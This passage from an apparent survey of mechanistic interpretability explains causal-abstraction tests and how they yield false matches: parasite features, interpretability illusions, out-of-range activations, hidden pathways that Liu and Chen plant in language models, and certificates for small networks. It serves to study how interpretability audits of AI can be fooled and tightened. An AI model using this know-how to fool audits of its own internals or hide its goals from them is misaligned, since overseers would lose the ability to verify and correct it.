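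They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. It began to get the names right at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage they tested, including before training. The scores for rotations followed the model's performance more closely and were nearly perfect only at the end. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task themselves.

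The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models because they break the fifth assumption. They can still score perfectly because the test chooses prompts at random, so the base and the source are hardly ever identical. When they are identical, an untrained model still answers badly, so the match isn't exact. On any other pair, the map can change the activations. Random weights probably scramble the prompt without destroying the information in it, so the map can extract the giver's identity from the scrambled activations, and its inverse can write activations that produce the right name. So it is mostly the map that solves the task. Comparing the IIA with the model's ordinary accuracy reveals the problem immediately in these cases, but not when the network solves the task.

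The training and test data shared names, though no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even when the map had 16 layers. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the rotation reasonably well. The test with new names separated the trained network from the untrained one, but they tried it on only one layer of one model.

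### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers have worried about a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a simple view of computation, an ordinary object such as a rock implements any program. A program passes through a series of states, and so does a rock as it warms up and cools down. If we pair the rock's first state with the program's first state, its second with the second, and so on, the rock appears to run the program.

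David Chalmers replied that this view puts too few conditions on the pairing. A computational state has several parts, and each needs its own counterpart in the physical system. The causal relations between the parts must also match, including what would have happened if some of them had been in a different state. The rock fails because the pairing covers only what actually happened to it.

The maps in the theorem meet similar requirements, since each variable has its own coordinate and changing it has the predicted effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore see the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. But it is narrower in one way, because a network implements only the algorithms for a task it solves, whereas the rock was supposed to implement every computation.

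### Control without prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that people usually welcome theorems that let us infer internal structure from behaviour, such as the result that robust agents learn causal models, and that we could welcome the theorem behind these maps too. Its proof shows how to control the network in terms we understand, by making it act as if one variable had a different value while the others stay the same. On an influential account of explanation, a good explanation identifies what would change the outcome and answers questions about what would happen if things were different. The maps do both, so Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept them as sufficient for implementing a computation, at least when the aim is to explain one fixed task.

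In the umbrella example, setting the first neuron to 5 reliably produces the behaviour of an agent in a suit that expects rain. But to build the map, we had to work out the right decision for each mixture of situations and then look for activations that produce it. Anyone who can do that could set the decision directly, so the map adds little control. Geiger, Harding and Icard also concede that the required interventions may be too complex to carry out.

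They think prediction is missing. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and most tasks include cases nobody has listed. Suppose we add a third forecast, "drizzle", with a 0.4 probability of rain. The agent model predicts that the umbrella is worth carrying with a suit (0.4 × 5 = 2) but not with a raincoat (0.4 × 1 = 0.4). The numbering network will assign numbers to the new situations, but our map has no rule for translating those numbers into beliefs. If a network instead had an activation that rose steadily with the probability of rain, we could use the rule we had already found to predict what the network would do.

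This favours encodings that the system itself uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this could justify using linear maps for neural networks, though the right restriction may be different for brains. They add that to predict how a system will adapt to new tasks, we also need to know how it learns.

### Predicting when a model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables found with linear maps help with prediction. They studied five tasks, mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict whether its answer to a new prompt would be correct. One task was the price comparison from the Alpaca experiment. Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, works like this:

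1. Use distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts to find the network's version of a high-level variable, such as whether the price is above the lower bound.
2. Run the network on the new prompt and copy the variable's value into runs on several prompts that the network is known to answer correctly.
3. Check how often the outputs change as the high-level model predicts. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the network will answer the new prompt correctly.

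The researchers compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores below, for the price task, give the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
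| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The probe was best on ordinary prompts but did little better than guessing when the currency changed, for example from dollars to lira. Counterfactual simulation's score fell much less. It was the best method for eight of the ten kinds of change that Huang and colleagues tried, which also included typing errors, rephrased prompts and other languages. The figures in the table are for a version of counterfactual simulation that compares final answers. A version that compares the probabilities of the first few tokens scored only 0.624 when the currency changed.

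A high IIA didn't guarantee that a variable would predict whether the model would be right. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted this poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when it goes on to make a mistake. Huang and colleagues suggest using prediction as a second criterion when two candidate locations have a similar IIA.

These results support the idea that linear maps can find encodings the network also uses on prompts outside the search. They don't show that nonlinear maps would have done worse, because the study didn't include any. The method also predicts only whether an answer will be right, not which wrong answer the model will give. Still, a similar method could be useful for agent models. Before applying a theorem to a new situation, one could copy the network's belief from that situation into familiar ones and check that it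 still affects decisions as the agent model predicts.

### How much a restriction achieves

If we allow only rotations, we can rule out the agent model in the umbrella example. All four activations lie on a straight line, so if we rotate them, swap some coordinates and rotate back, the first neuron's value is between its values in the two runs. When we copy the belief from situation 3 into situation 2, that value is between 2 and 3, and the network's output is to leave the umbrella. The agent model's prediction is to carry the umbrella, so this swap fails under every rotation.

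In general, a rotation can't send each mixed point to a separate destination, as the proof requires. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable angles, but a rotation of Alpaca's 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million, enough that it could fit 20,000 training examples by accident. This may be why rotations partly fitted even the version of Alpaca with random weights, until the prompts changed. The test therefore needs new inputs as well as a restricted map.

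The restriction can also cause the test to miss real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a list of symbols nonlinearly. The direction of a vector gives the symbol, and its length gives the symbol's position in the list. As of August 2025, they knew of no nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss a real match, unrestricted maps make any model fit, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in between. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) use only linear maps because they consider a successful match weaker evidence if the map is nonlinear.

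A reasonable compromise for an agent model is to fix the type of map in advance, run the same search on an untrained network of the same design, and test the result on inputs with new content. New combinations of familiar content aren't enough, as the experiment with names showed. For a network that chooses between gambles, the test should include prizes and probabilities that were absent from the search. These precautions would have caught the false matches in untrained networks, which were the most damaging part of the objection. They don't rule out every false match in a trained network, even if the map is limited to rotations, or guarantee that only one algorithm will pass.

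### Several algorithms in one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found multiple matches without nonlinear alignment maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried to match the intermediate steps of two XOR algorithms, built from different logic gates, directly to groups of neurons. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different alignments in total.

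As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once, up to four, had fewer alignments. XOR on two inputs is an extreme case because its four possible inputs allow very few different swaps, and a richer task could exclude more candidates. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks has to show why it would.

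Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA also leaves part of the algorithm untested, because it counts only outputs. In a multiple-choice task, they replaced the algorithm with a list of the four answer labels and a rule that a swap should transfer the choice from the source to the base. On a standard set of tasks, with the same data and training budget, their method found variables about as well as the usual method, which requires a full algorithm. A high score for "the position of the right answer" is therefore evidence that the network has such a variable, but not that it finds the answer the way the high-level model does. Similarly, a high score for an agent's chosen action is no evidence that the agent chose it by comparing expected utilities.

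Méloux and colleagues consider the view that having several valid explanations is harmless as long as each one helps to predict or control the network. When an explanation is used as a bridging premise, whether having several is harmless depends on the theorem. If every model that passes the tests satisfies the theorem's assumptions, we don't need to know which one is right. But if one chooses by expected utility and another follows a fixed list of rules, we can't conclude from the tests that a theorem about utility maximisers applies. The next experiment should then be a swap for which the two models predict different results, using maps fixed beforehand.

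## The carried digit in Llama: shared directions and false matches

If researchers allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations, they can no longer make every network fit every algorithm for its task. But a linear map can still produce a false match by combining two unrelated directions in a network's activations. The combination can pass repeated swaps as if it were a single variable.

### Why researchers search over directions

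Swapping single neurons would be safer, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they help represent several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both rain and French text, copying its activation from another run changes how the network represents both.

Many researchers therefore accept the *linear representation hypothesis*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* as the idea that networks encode concepts as directions, or small sets of directions, in the space of activations. The state's projection onto a direction gives the concept's value. If the directions are at right angles, a rotation can give each concept its own coordinate, and distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to find that rotation. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the idea that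 networks spread concepts over many neurons goes back to the 1980s.

When a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*, the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives a minimal case with three concepts in two dimensions. If their directions are 120° apart, the state (1, 0) has a value of 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others. When only one concept is present, its value is the only positive one, which still identifies it. But the three values always add up to 0, so setting two of them determines the third. No rotation can give each concept its own coordinate, because there are only two coordinates.

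### A gender signal that changes the verb

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a search over directions can go wrong by finding a *parasite feature*. This feature combines two directions that the network itself doesn't connect: a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a *steering direction*, which changes the output when someone moves the activations along it.

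Suppose a layer of a language model has two activations. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second controls the verb, which is "is" if the activation is negative and "are" if it is positive. The base input, "The man next to the counter", gives the activations (−1, −0.5). The source input, "The woman next to the counter", gives (1, −0.5). The second activation is the same because both subjects are singular.

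Now suppose someone claims that the network contains a variable that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. They test this by swapping the states' projections onto the direction at 45° to both axes:

1. The projection of a state (*g*, *n*) onto this direction is (*g* + *n*)/√2, so it is −1.5/√2 for the base and 0.5/√2 for the source.
2. To give the base the source's projection, they have to move it by 2/√2 along the direction, which adds 1 to both activations.
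3. The new state is (0, 0.5). Its second activation is positive, so the verb changes to "are".

The swap has the predicted effect even though the network never uses gender. Copying from the man to the woman gives (0, −1.5) and "is", also as predicted.

As with the untrained networks, the mistake is visible in the network's answers when nothing is swapped. The network continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", but the claimed variable predicts "are".

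### Three conditions for a false match

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce such a match under three conditions:

1. *Steering.* There is a direction along which the network gives the output for value 1 whenever the projection is above a threshold δ_steer, and the output for value 0 whenever it is below −δ_steer.
2. *Discrimination.* There is a direction along which every input in one group has a projection above δ_disc, and every input in the other has one below −δ_disc.
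3. *Separation.* The two directions are not parallel, and

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}>\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}.$$

Here ε_gap is the smallest distance between the absolute value of any state's steering projection and the threshold. ε_max is the largest absolute steering projection, and ε_spread is the largest difference between discriminative projections within a group.

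If the two directions are at right angles, the map in the proof turns a difference of *t* along the discriminative direction into a shift of λ*t* along the steering direction. λ must be larger than the right side of the inequality so that swaps between groups push every state past the threshold, and smaller than the left side so that swaps within a group push no state across it. For example, suppose δ_disc is 0.9, the spread within each gender is 0.2, all steering projections are −0.5 and δ_steer is 0.1. Any λ between 0.33 and 2 then meets both conditions.

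None of the conditions requires the network to use the first direction to set the second. The proof also shows that swaps within a group leave the output unchanged, but this agrees with the algorithm only if the network gives the same answers as the algorithm. The theorem is therefore most worrying for networks that solve the task by a different method.

Rotations are less flexible because they can't amplify a difference. In the example, a rotation can turn a difference in gender into a shift of at most half its size in the second activation. If the gender activation were ±0.4 instead of ±1, the swap at 45° would give (0, −0.1) and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map could instead use gender and "number minus gender" as coordinates. Copying the gender while holding the second coordinate fixed would give (0.4, 0.3), and the verb would change. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar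 theorem for rotations, but it requires δ_disc to be larger than ε_max + δ_steer and the spread within each group to be limited along both directions.

### The carry in two-digit addition

A false match is more likely to mislead researchers when the variable is plausible. A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that language models may add two-digit numbers as people do on paper, by adding the ones digits, adding the tens digits, and storing a *carry* that is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9. The carry is 1 in 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 in 18 + 11 = 29. If so, copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 81.

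Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of these sums right, but searches limited to rotations had failed to find the carry. Sutter and colleagues made the map slightly more flexible by adding a linear step after the rotation that rescales and mixes two of the coordinates. They then swapped one of the two results. With 34,400 training pairs, they found a match in layer 20 that also worked on new sums.

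They then removed the two-dimensional subspace from the layer and let the network finish the calculation. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent over ten trials. The drop is larger than the reported variation of 0.13 points among the random trials, but far smaller than expected if Llama used this subspace to carry, because many of the sums need a carry.

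Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for removed parts, so this result is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't use the subspace. Llama may also represent the carry elsewhere, in a nonlinear form.

In a second check, at least as persuasive as the first, the researchers repeated the search with absurd versions of the algorithm, in which the carry changes the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version was at least 96.6 per cent accurate, so the method would have wrongly confirmed, for example, that Llama adds 7 when it carries.

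For the third check, they moved test prompts to points all over the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed at each point. For the carry, the original prompts formed two groups along one diagonal, in a region where the output didn't change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal. By contrast, when they searched another model, Pythia-1B, for a genuine variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

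### From gender to number, and from food to sentiment

Sutter and colleagues also looked for the false link between gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, which handles both kinds of agreement correctly. They trained the map on 400 sentence pairs to make verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. On new pairs, swaps in layer 4 strongly shifted the verb as intended, and the plane showed the same two diagonals as for the carry.

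The more flexible map also did better than a rotation in Qwen2-1.5B, raising the odds of the target verb about 17-fold at its best layer, compared with 8-fold for the rotation. In GPT-2 medium, however, both raised the odds about 12-fold, so limiting the search to rotations doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

Testing on new content doesn't reliably catch false matches either. In another experiment, Llama read a sentence such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and then judged its sentiment. The researchers trained the map to make the topic control the judgement, with food counting as negative and entertainment as positive. The test sentences used none of the nouns or adjectives from the map's training, yet swaps between topics still raised the probability of the target judgement relative to the other one by a factor of 37. New words had exposed the false matches in untrained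 networks, but Llama does distinguish food from entertainment, and that distinction carries over to new words.

### The earlier dispute over illusions

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues had described a closely related problem, which they called an *interpretability illusion*. It combines a *disconnected* direction, which varies between inputs but can't affect the output, with a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

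Their simplest network turns an input *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it always equals *x*. The first activation is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third alone determines the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two activations gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third activation had been copied from the source.

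They then studied GPT-2 small on prompts like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, where the next word should be the name of the person who receives something. They used DAS to find directions that store the order of the names, one among 3,072 neurons in a single layer and one in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The network condenses the values of the 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of their dimensions have no effect.

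The effect in the table is the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100 per cent means the swap reversed the preference on average.

| Where they swapped | Effect | Effect without the disconnected part | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

In the single layer, most of the effect therefore depended on activations that don't influence the rest of the network. Swapping all the layer's neurons at once slightly increased the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

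Wu and colleagues rejected the word "illusion" and argued that the test can misclassify a genuine variable. In the simple network, the third activation carries *x*, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that can't affect the output. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remaining direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the third activation would count as an illusion under the proposed test.

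Wu and colleagues also read the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 got 91.6 per cent of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a network often contribute to the same task, so a part that halves the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. They had also run an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that a direction trained this way may only return the source's answer.

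The reply shows that a match isn't false just because it relies partly on ignored activations. The result with random weights is harder to dismiss, because a direction that works equally well without the layer's learned weights isn't evidence of what the layer learned. Part of this dispute doesn't apply to parasite features. The objection to them is that the network doesn't use the discriminative direction to set the activation along the steering direction. That objection applies even if the discriminative direction has real effects elsewhere and the network uses the steering direction all the time.

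### Activations outside their normal range

An interchange intervention copies only values that real inputs produce, but it may combine them in new ways. In the gender example, the swap produced a gender value of 0, although every real subject has a value of −1 or 1. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such new combinations are almost unavoidable with enough swaps. If the normal states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Swaps always stay within the normal states only if those states fill a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

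Grant and colleagues call such a departure *harmless* if it doesn't affect the later computation that a claim is about. They call it *pernicious* if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs never use, or changes behaviour in ways the test doesn't measure. In the setting of the Alpaca price experiment, penalizing unusual activations during the search kept the swapped states closer to normal without reducing accuracy.

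However, closeness alone doesn't show that a swap worked for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could activate after a swap. Liu and Chen switched them off to identify which successful swaps had depended on them.

They then tested whether the distance from the nearest normal state identified the false successes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the models chose between "he" and "she", the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes tended to be closer to a normal state than the genuine ones.

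Their alternative is to repeat the swap while holding later neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same output. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When only the combination of activations was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in most of these cases.

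DAS was good at finding the hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps. In Qwen2.5-7B it flagged about 30 per cent on one task, but only after Liu and Chen had barred the search from the directions most likely to hold the genuine variable. These results suggest that searches don't often rely on out-of-range neurons in ordinary models, but they give little evidence about pathways that keep every neuron in range.

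### When a block of activations keeps its meaning

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from a genuine match and ask which changes of coordinates preserve it. Each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates, and interventions set whole blocks. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every such match if and only if it applies an invertible change within each block and then reorders the coordinates. One also has to keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable.

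Mixing blocks can destroy the match. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 0 or 1, and we replace *x*₁ with a coordinate that is 1 if the two differ. Setting the new coordinate to 0 then copies *x*₂ into *x*₁ instead of setting *x*₁ to a fixed value. The map that describes a state by gender and "number minus gender" also mixes two blocks, so changing gender changes number too.

The theorem matters when two networks store the same variable in different internal coordinates. An edit to a whole block can carry over from one network to the other, even if the individual coordinates have no common meaning. Zaghw and colleagues transferred such edits with little error between small networks trained separately on artificial data. But the theorem assumes an exact match and known blocks. It can't show whether a block found by DAS is genuine.

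### A goal assembled from two directions

The same mistake could occur with an agent model. Suppose a network that navigates a grid heads for cheese when a lamp is on and for water when it is off. In the agent model, the lamp sets the goal and a planner finds a route to it. The network might instead follow a long list of rules, one for each combination of lamp and layout.

One direction in this network responds to the lamp. Another might switch its moves from the water to the cheese, perhaps because the network uses that direction when the water is out of reach. A linear map could combine the two into a "goal" that passes every swap test. The network's ordinary behaviour would not reveal the error, because the network does respond to the lamp. A theorem about goal-directed agents might then predict that the network will find the cheese in a new layout, even though it has no rule for that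 layout.

The search in Llama found a way to add 7 to any sum, which requires different outputs for different prompts. So a goal is not necessarily hard to imitate just because it has to produce different moves in different layouts.

A claim to have found a goal therefore needs more than successful swaps:

1. *Change one input at a time.* Switch the lamp and leave everything else the same. If the network's moves don't change, the lamp doesn't set its goal. This test catches the link between gender and verbs, but not the false carry or the list of rules.
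2. *Remove the candidate.* Delete the goal's directions and compare the damage with that from deleting random directions. If the network pursues its goals as well as before, it probably doesn't need them, although other parts may be compensating.
3. *Search for absurd goals.* Use the same method to look for a variable that sends the network to the nearest wall when the lamp is on. If this works equally well, the original score is poor evidence.
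4. *Map the plane.* Check whether ordinary states with the lamp on already lie in the region where the network heads for the cheese.
5. *Trace the connection.* Find the parts of the network that set the candidate variable and the parts that use it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream, and researchers could follow similar links in the weights of the Sokoban planner.
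6. *Keep later activations normal.* Repeat the swaps while holding later neurons within their usual ranges. If the effect disappears, the swap probably relied on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. If it remains, the match could still be false, because a parasite feature can work through activations that are all within their normal ranges.

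## Small networks audited exhaustively: what a certificate requires and costs

The checks for a lamp-controlled goal cover only a sample of swaps, so a network that passed them could still fail on an untried swap. If a network is small enough, researchers can try every intervention up to a certain size. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) did this with networks that read handwritten digits and used the results to check a method that gives a guarantee after only a few interventions.

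Each image shows three digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits of 5 or above count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one. The network has to decide whether the selected digit is large. If the digits are 7, 2 and 9, the pointer selects the 9, so the answer is "yes".

In every image the auditor observes, large digits are red and small digits are green, so a network could solve the task using colour alone. If we recolour the 7 green, a network that uses shape still selects the 9 and answers "yes", but one that uses colour treats the pointer as small, selects the green 2 and answers "no".

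### Narrowing down 64 candidates

Khanzadeh and colleagues designed the networks to make the internal variables easy to find. In most of them, a separate subnetwork processes each digit and ends in a single neuron with two possible values, and a final block computes the answer from these three bits. In the high-level model, each bit depends on its digit's size and ink.

The auditor records the bits and answers for 5,000 images. These show what each bit does for small green digits and large red ones, but the other two combinations never occur. That leaves four possibilities for each bit:

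| The bit responds to | Small red digit | Large green digit |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 1 |
| Ink | 1 | 0 |
| Both (1 only if large and red) | 0 | 0 |
| Either (1 if large or red) | 1 | 1 |

With three digits, there are 4³ = 64 candidate models. An intervention can replace a digit with one of the other size or change its ink. There are six such variables, so 6 interventions change one variable and 15 change two. The auditor chooses a limit on the number of changed variables and then proceeds as follows:

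1. Find an intervention within the limit on which the remaining candidates disagree, preferably one that changes few variables.
2. Carry it out on the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong answer.
3. Stop when the remaining candidates agree on every intervention within the limit.

If the true model is among the candidates, the auditor never discards it, because its predictions are always right. When the procedure stops, all the remaining candidates make the same predictions as the true model for every intervention within the limit, so the auditor can use any of them to predict the network's response correctly without knowing which one is true.

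Each answer is "yes" or "no", so no question is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining candidates. Guaranteeing that 64 candidates can be separated therefore takes at least six answers. With a limit of two changes, the procedure never needed more than six.

### What the audits found

Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 50 networks, each on 50 images. The last column gives the error rate of the intended model, which relies on shape, over interventions that make at most two changes to the image.

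| Networks | Number | Accuracy on ordinary images | Intended model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink always matched size in training | 5 | 100.0% | 52% |
| Ink matched size 99% of the time | 5 | 99.7% | 6% |
| Ink matched size 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 98.6% | 1% |
| Each bit trained to follow a randomly chosen row of the first table | 20 | 99.0% | 33% |
| Pointer's bit bypassed | 10 | 100.0% | 52% |

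The first five networks had perfect accuracy because the ink was never misleading. More observation of the same sort would not have exposed the problem. For a typical image, two of the candidates disagree on about 72 per cent of the interventions. Any model an observer reports must be wrong for one of the two on at least half of those interventions, or 36 per cent of the total.

To check the certificates, the researchers ran every permitted intervention on the networks. No certificate failed in the 53,496 runs where the true model was among the candidates. These runs varied the limits and the rules for choosing the next intervention.

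Each certificate covers changes to one image only. The network's "answer" to a replaced digit is the majority result for five particular replacements, so the guarantee doesn't cover all handwriting. The procedure also saves few interventions here, since an auditor could run all 21. It saves more in a version with two pointers and four other digits, where there are 4,096 candidates. If the auditor can also change the bits, there are 3,535 interventions that change at most three variables, but the procedure needed only about 12.

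Khanzadeh and colleagues also let the ink vary continuously from green to red and required predictions to be accurate to within 0.05. The certificates were again correct whenever the true model was among the candidates. For 4 per cent of the images, the true model was not among the candidates, and 12 per cent of the certificates for those images were wrong.

### When every candidate is wrong

In the ten bypass networks, the pointer's bit encodes the pointer's size, but the final block uses a second pathway based on the pointer's ink instead of this bit. The certificates correctly predict the answers as long as the auditor changes only the image.

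If the auditor can also flip the bits, none of the 64 candidates is right, because in all of them the pointer's bit determines which digit the network selects. With a limit of two changes, the procedure still ended with a certificate every time, and every certificate was wrong. It tries only interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and they all predict the same effect for the pointer's bit. When flipping the bit changed nothing, the procedure treated the unchanged answer as information about the left digit.

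Trying 20 random interventions afterwards exposed 93 per cent of these false certificates.

An audit of an agent model could go wrong in the same way. If every candidate maximised expected utility and only the utility functions differed, the auditor could certify a utility function for a network that doesn't have one. The candidates should include some that aren't agents, and the auditor should also try interventions for which all the candidates predict the same result.

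### Proofs based on a network's mechanism

Another approach is to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, using an account of how the network works to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers. Each had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and had to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They did this by giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, then copying the number that got the most attention.

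A proof consists of a program that calculates a bound from the weights, plus a general argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

| Method | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
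| Also assume the worst case for groups of smaller numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second method works because of how attention mixes numbers. For example, if the network is right on all inputs like (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30), it is also right on their mixture, (10, 20, 50, 30), which then needs no separate check.

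The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. Closer approximations gave better bounds on the network's accuracy, even among proofs of the same type. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism. But the proof itself establishes only the accuracy bound. Running every input gives the best bound and requires no understanding of the mechanism, so a good bound supports an explanation only if the proof is also short.

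Small errors are the main obstacle to scaling up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound was useless.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports an attempt to generate such proofs automatically for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes stories. The researchers trained a *crosscoder*, which describes the activations in many layers using one shared list of features. If ε_l is the bound on the description's error after layer *l*, then

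$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+e_l,$$

where *K*_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and *e*_l is the error that the layer adds. If every layer adds 0.1 and can triple earlier errors, the bound grows to 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. For the language model as a whole, the bounds were too loose to guarantee anything, though they did provide some information within individual layers. Two years after the first compact proofs, nobody in this line of work had a useful bound for a whole language model of even this modest size.

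### Circuits that hold throughout a region

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. Researchers usually test circuits on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses a verifier, a program that can prove facts about a network's output for every input in a continuous region.

They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then had the verifier check whether any input close to one of the sample images could make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Starting from the whole network, they removed one part at a time and left it out only if the verifier could still prove agreement.

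The next table compares these circuits with ones found by sampling. The parts are neurons for the digits and image filters for the rest.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
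| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held throughout the region. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones but took thousands of times longer to find. These tests set the outputs of the removed parts to zero. Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits that keep working when the removed parts take any values that inputs in the region can produce. Only 33 to 63 per cent of circuits found with ordinary methods passed this second test.

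The guarantees apply to small image classifiers and to inputs near the chosen images. They show which parts are sufficient, but not what those parts compute. For the umbrella network, a certified circuit could contain every neuron needed for the decision, but the certificate would not show that any of them stores a belief.

### Which questions are hard in the worst case

A smaller circuit is easier to understand, but removing parts one at a time may not find the smallest one. Suppose a circuit has three neurons and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. One neuron copies input *x*₂, and the other two both copy *x*₁, so those two cancel out. Removing any single neuron changes the output for some inputs, but removing both copies of *x*₁ together never does.

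Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how the difficulty of searching for circuits grows with the size of a standard feedforward network.

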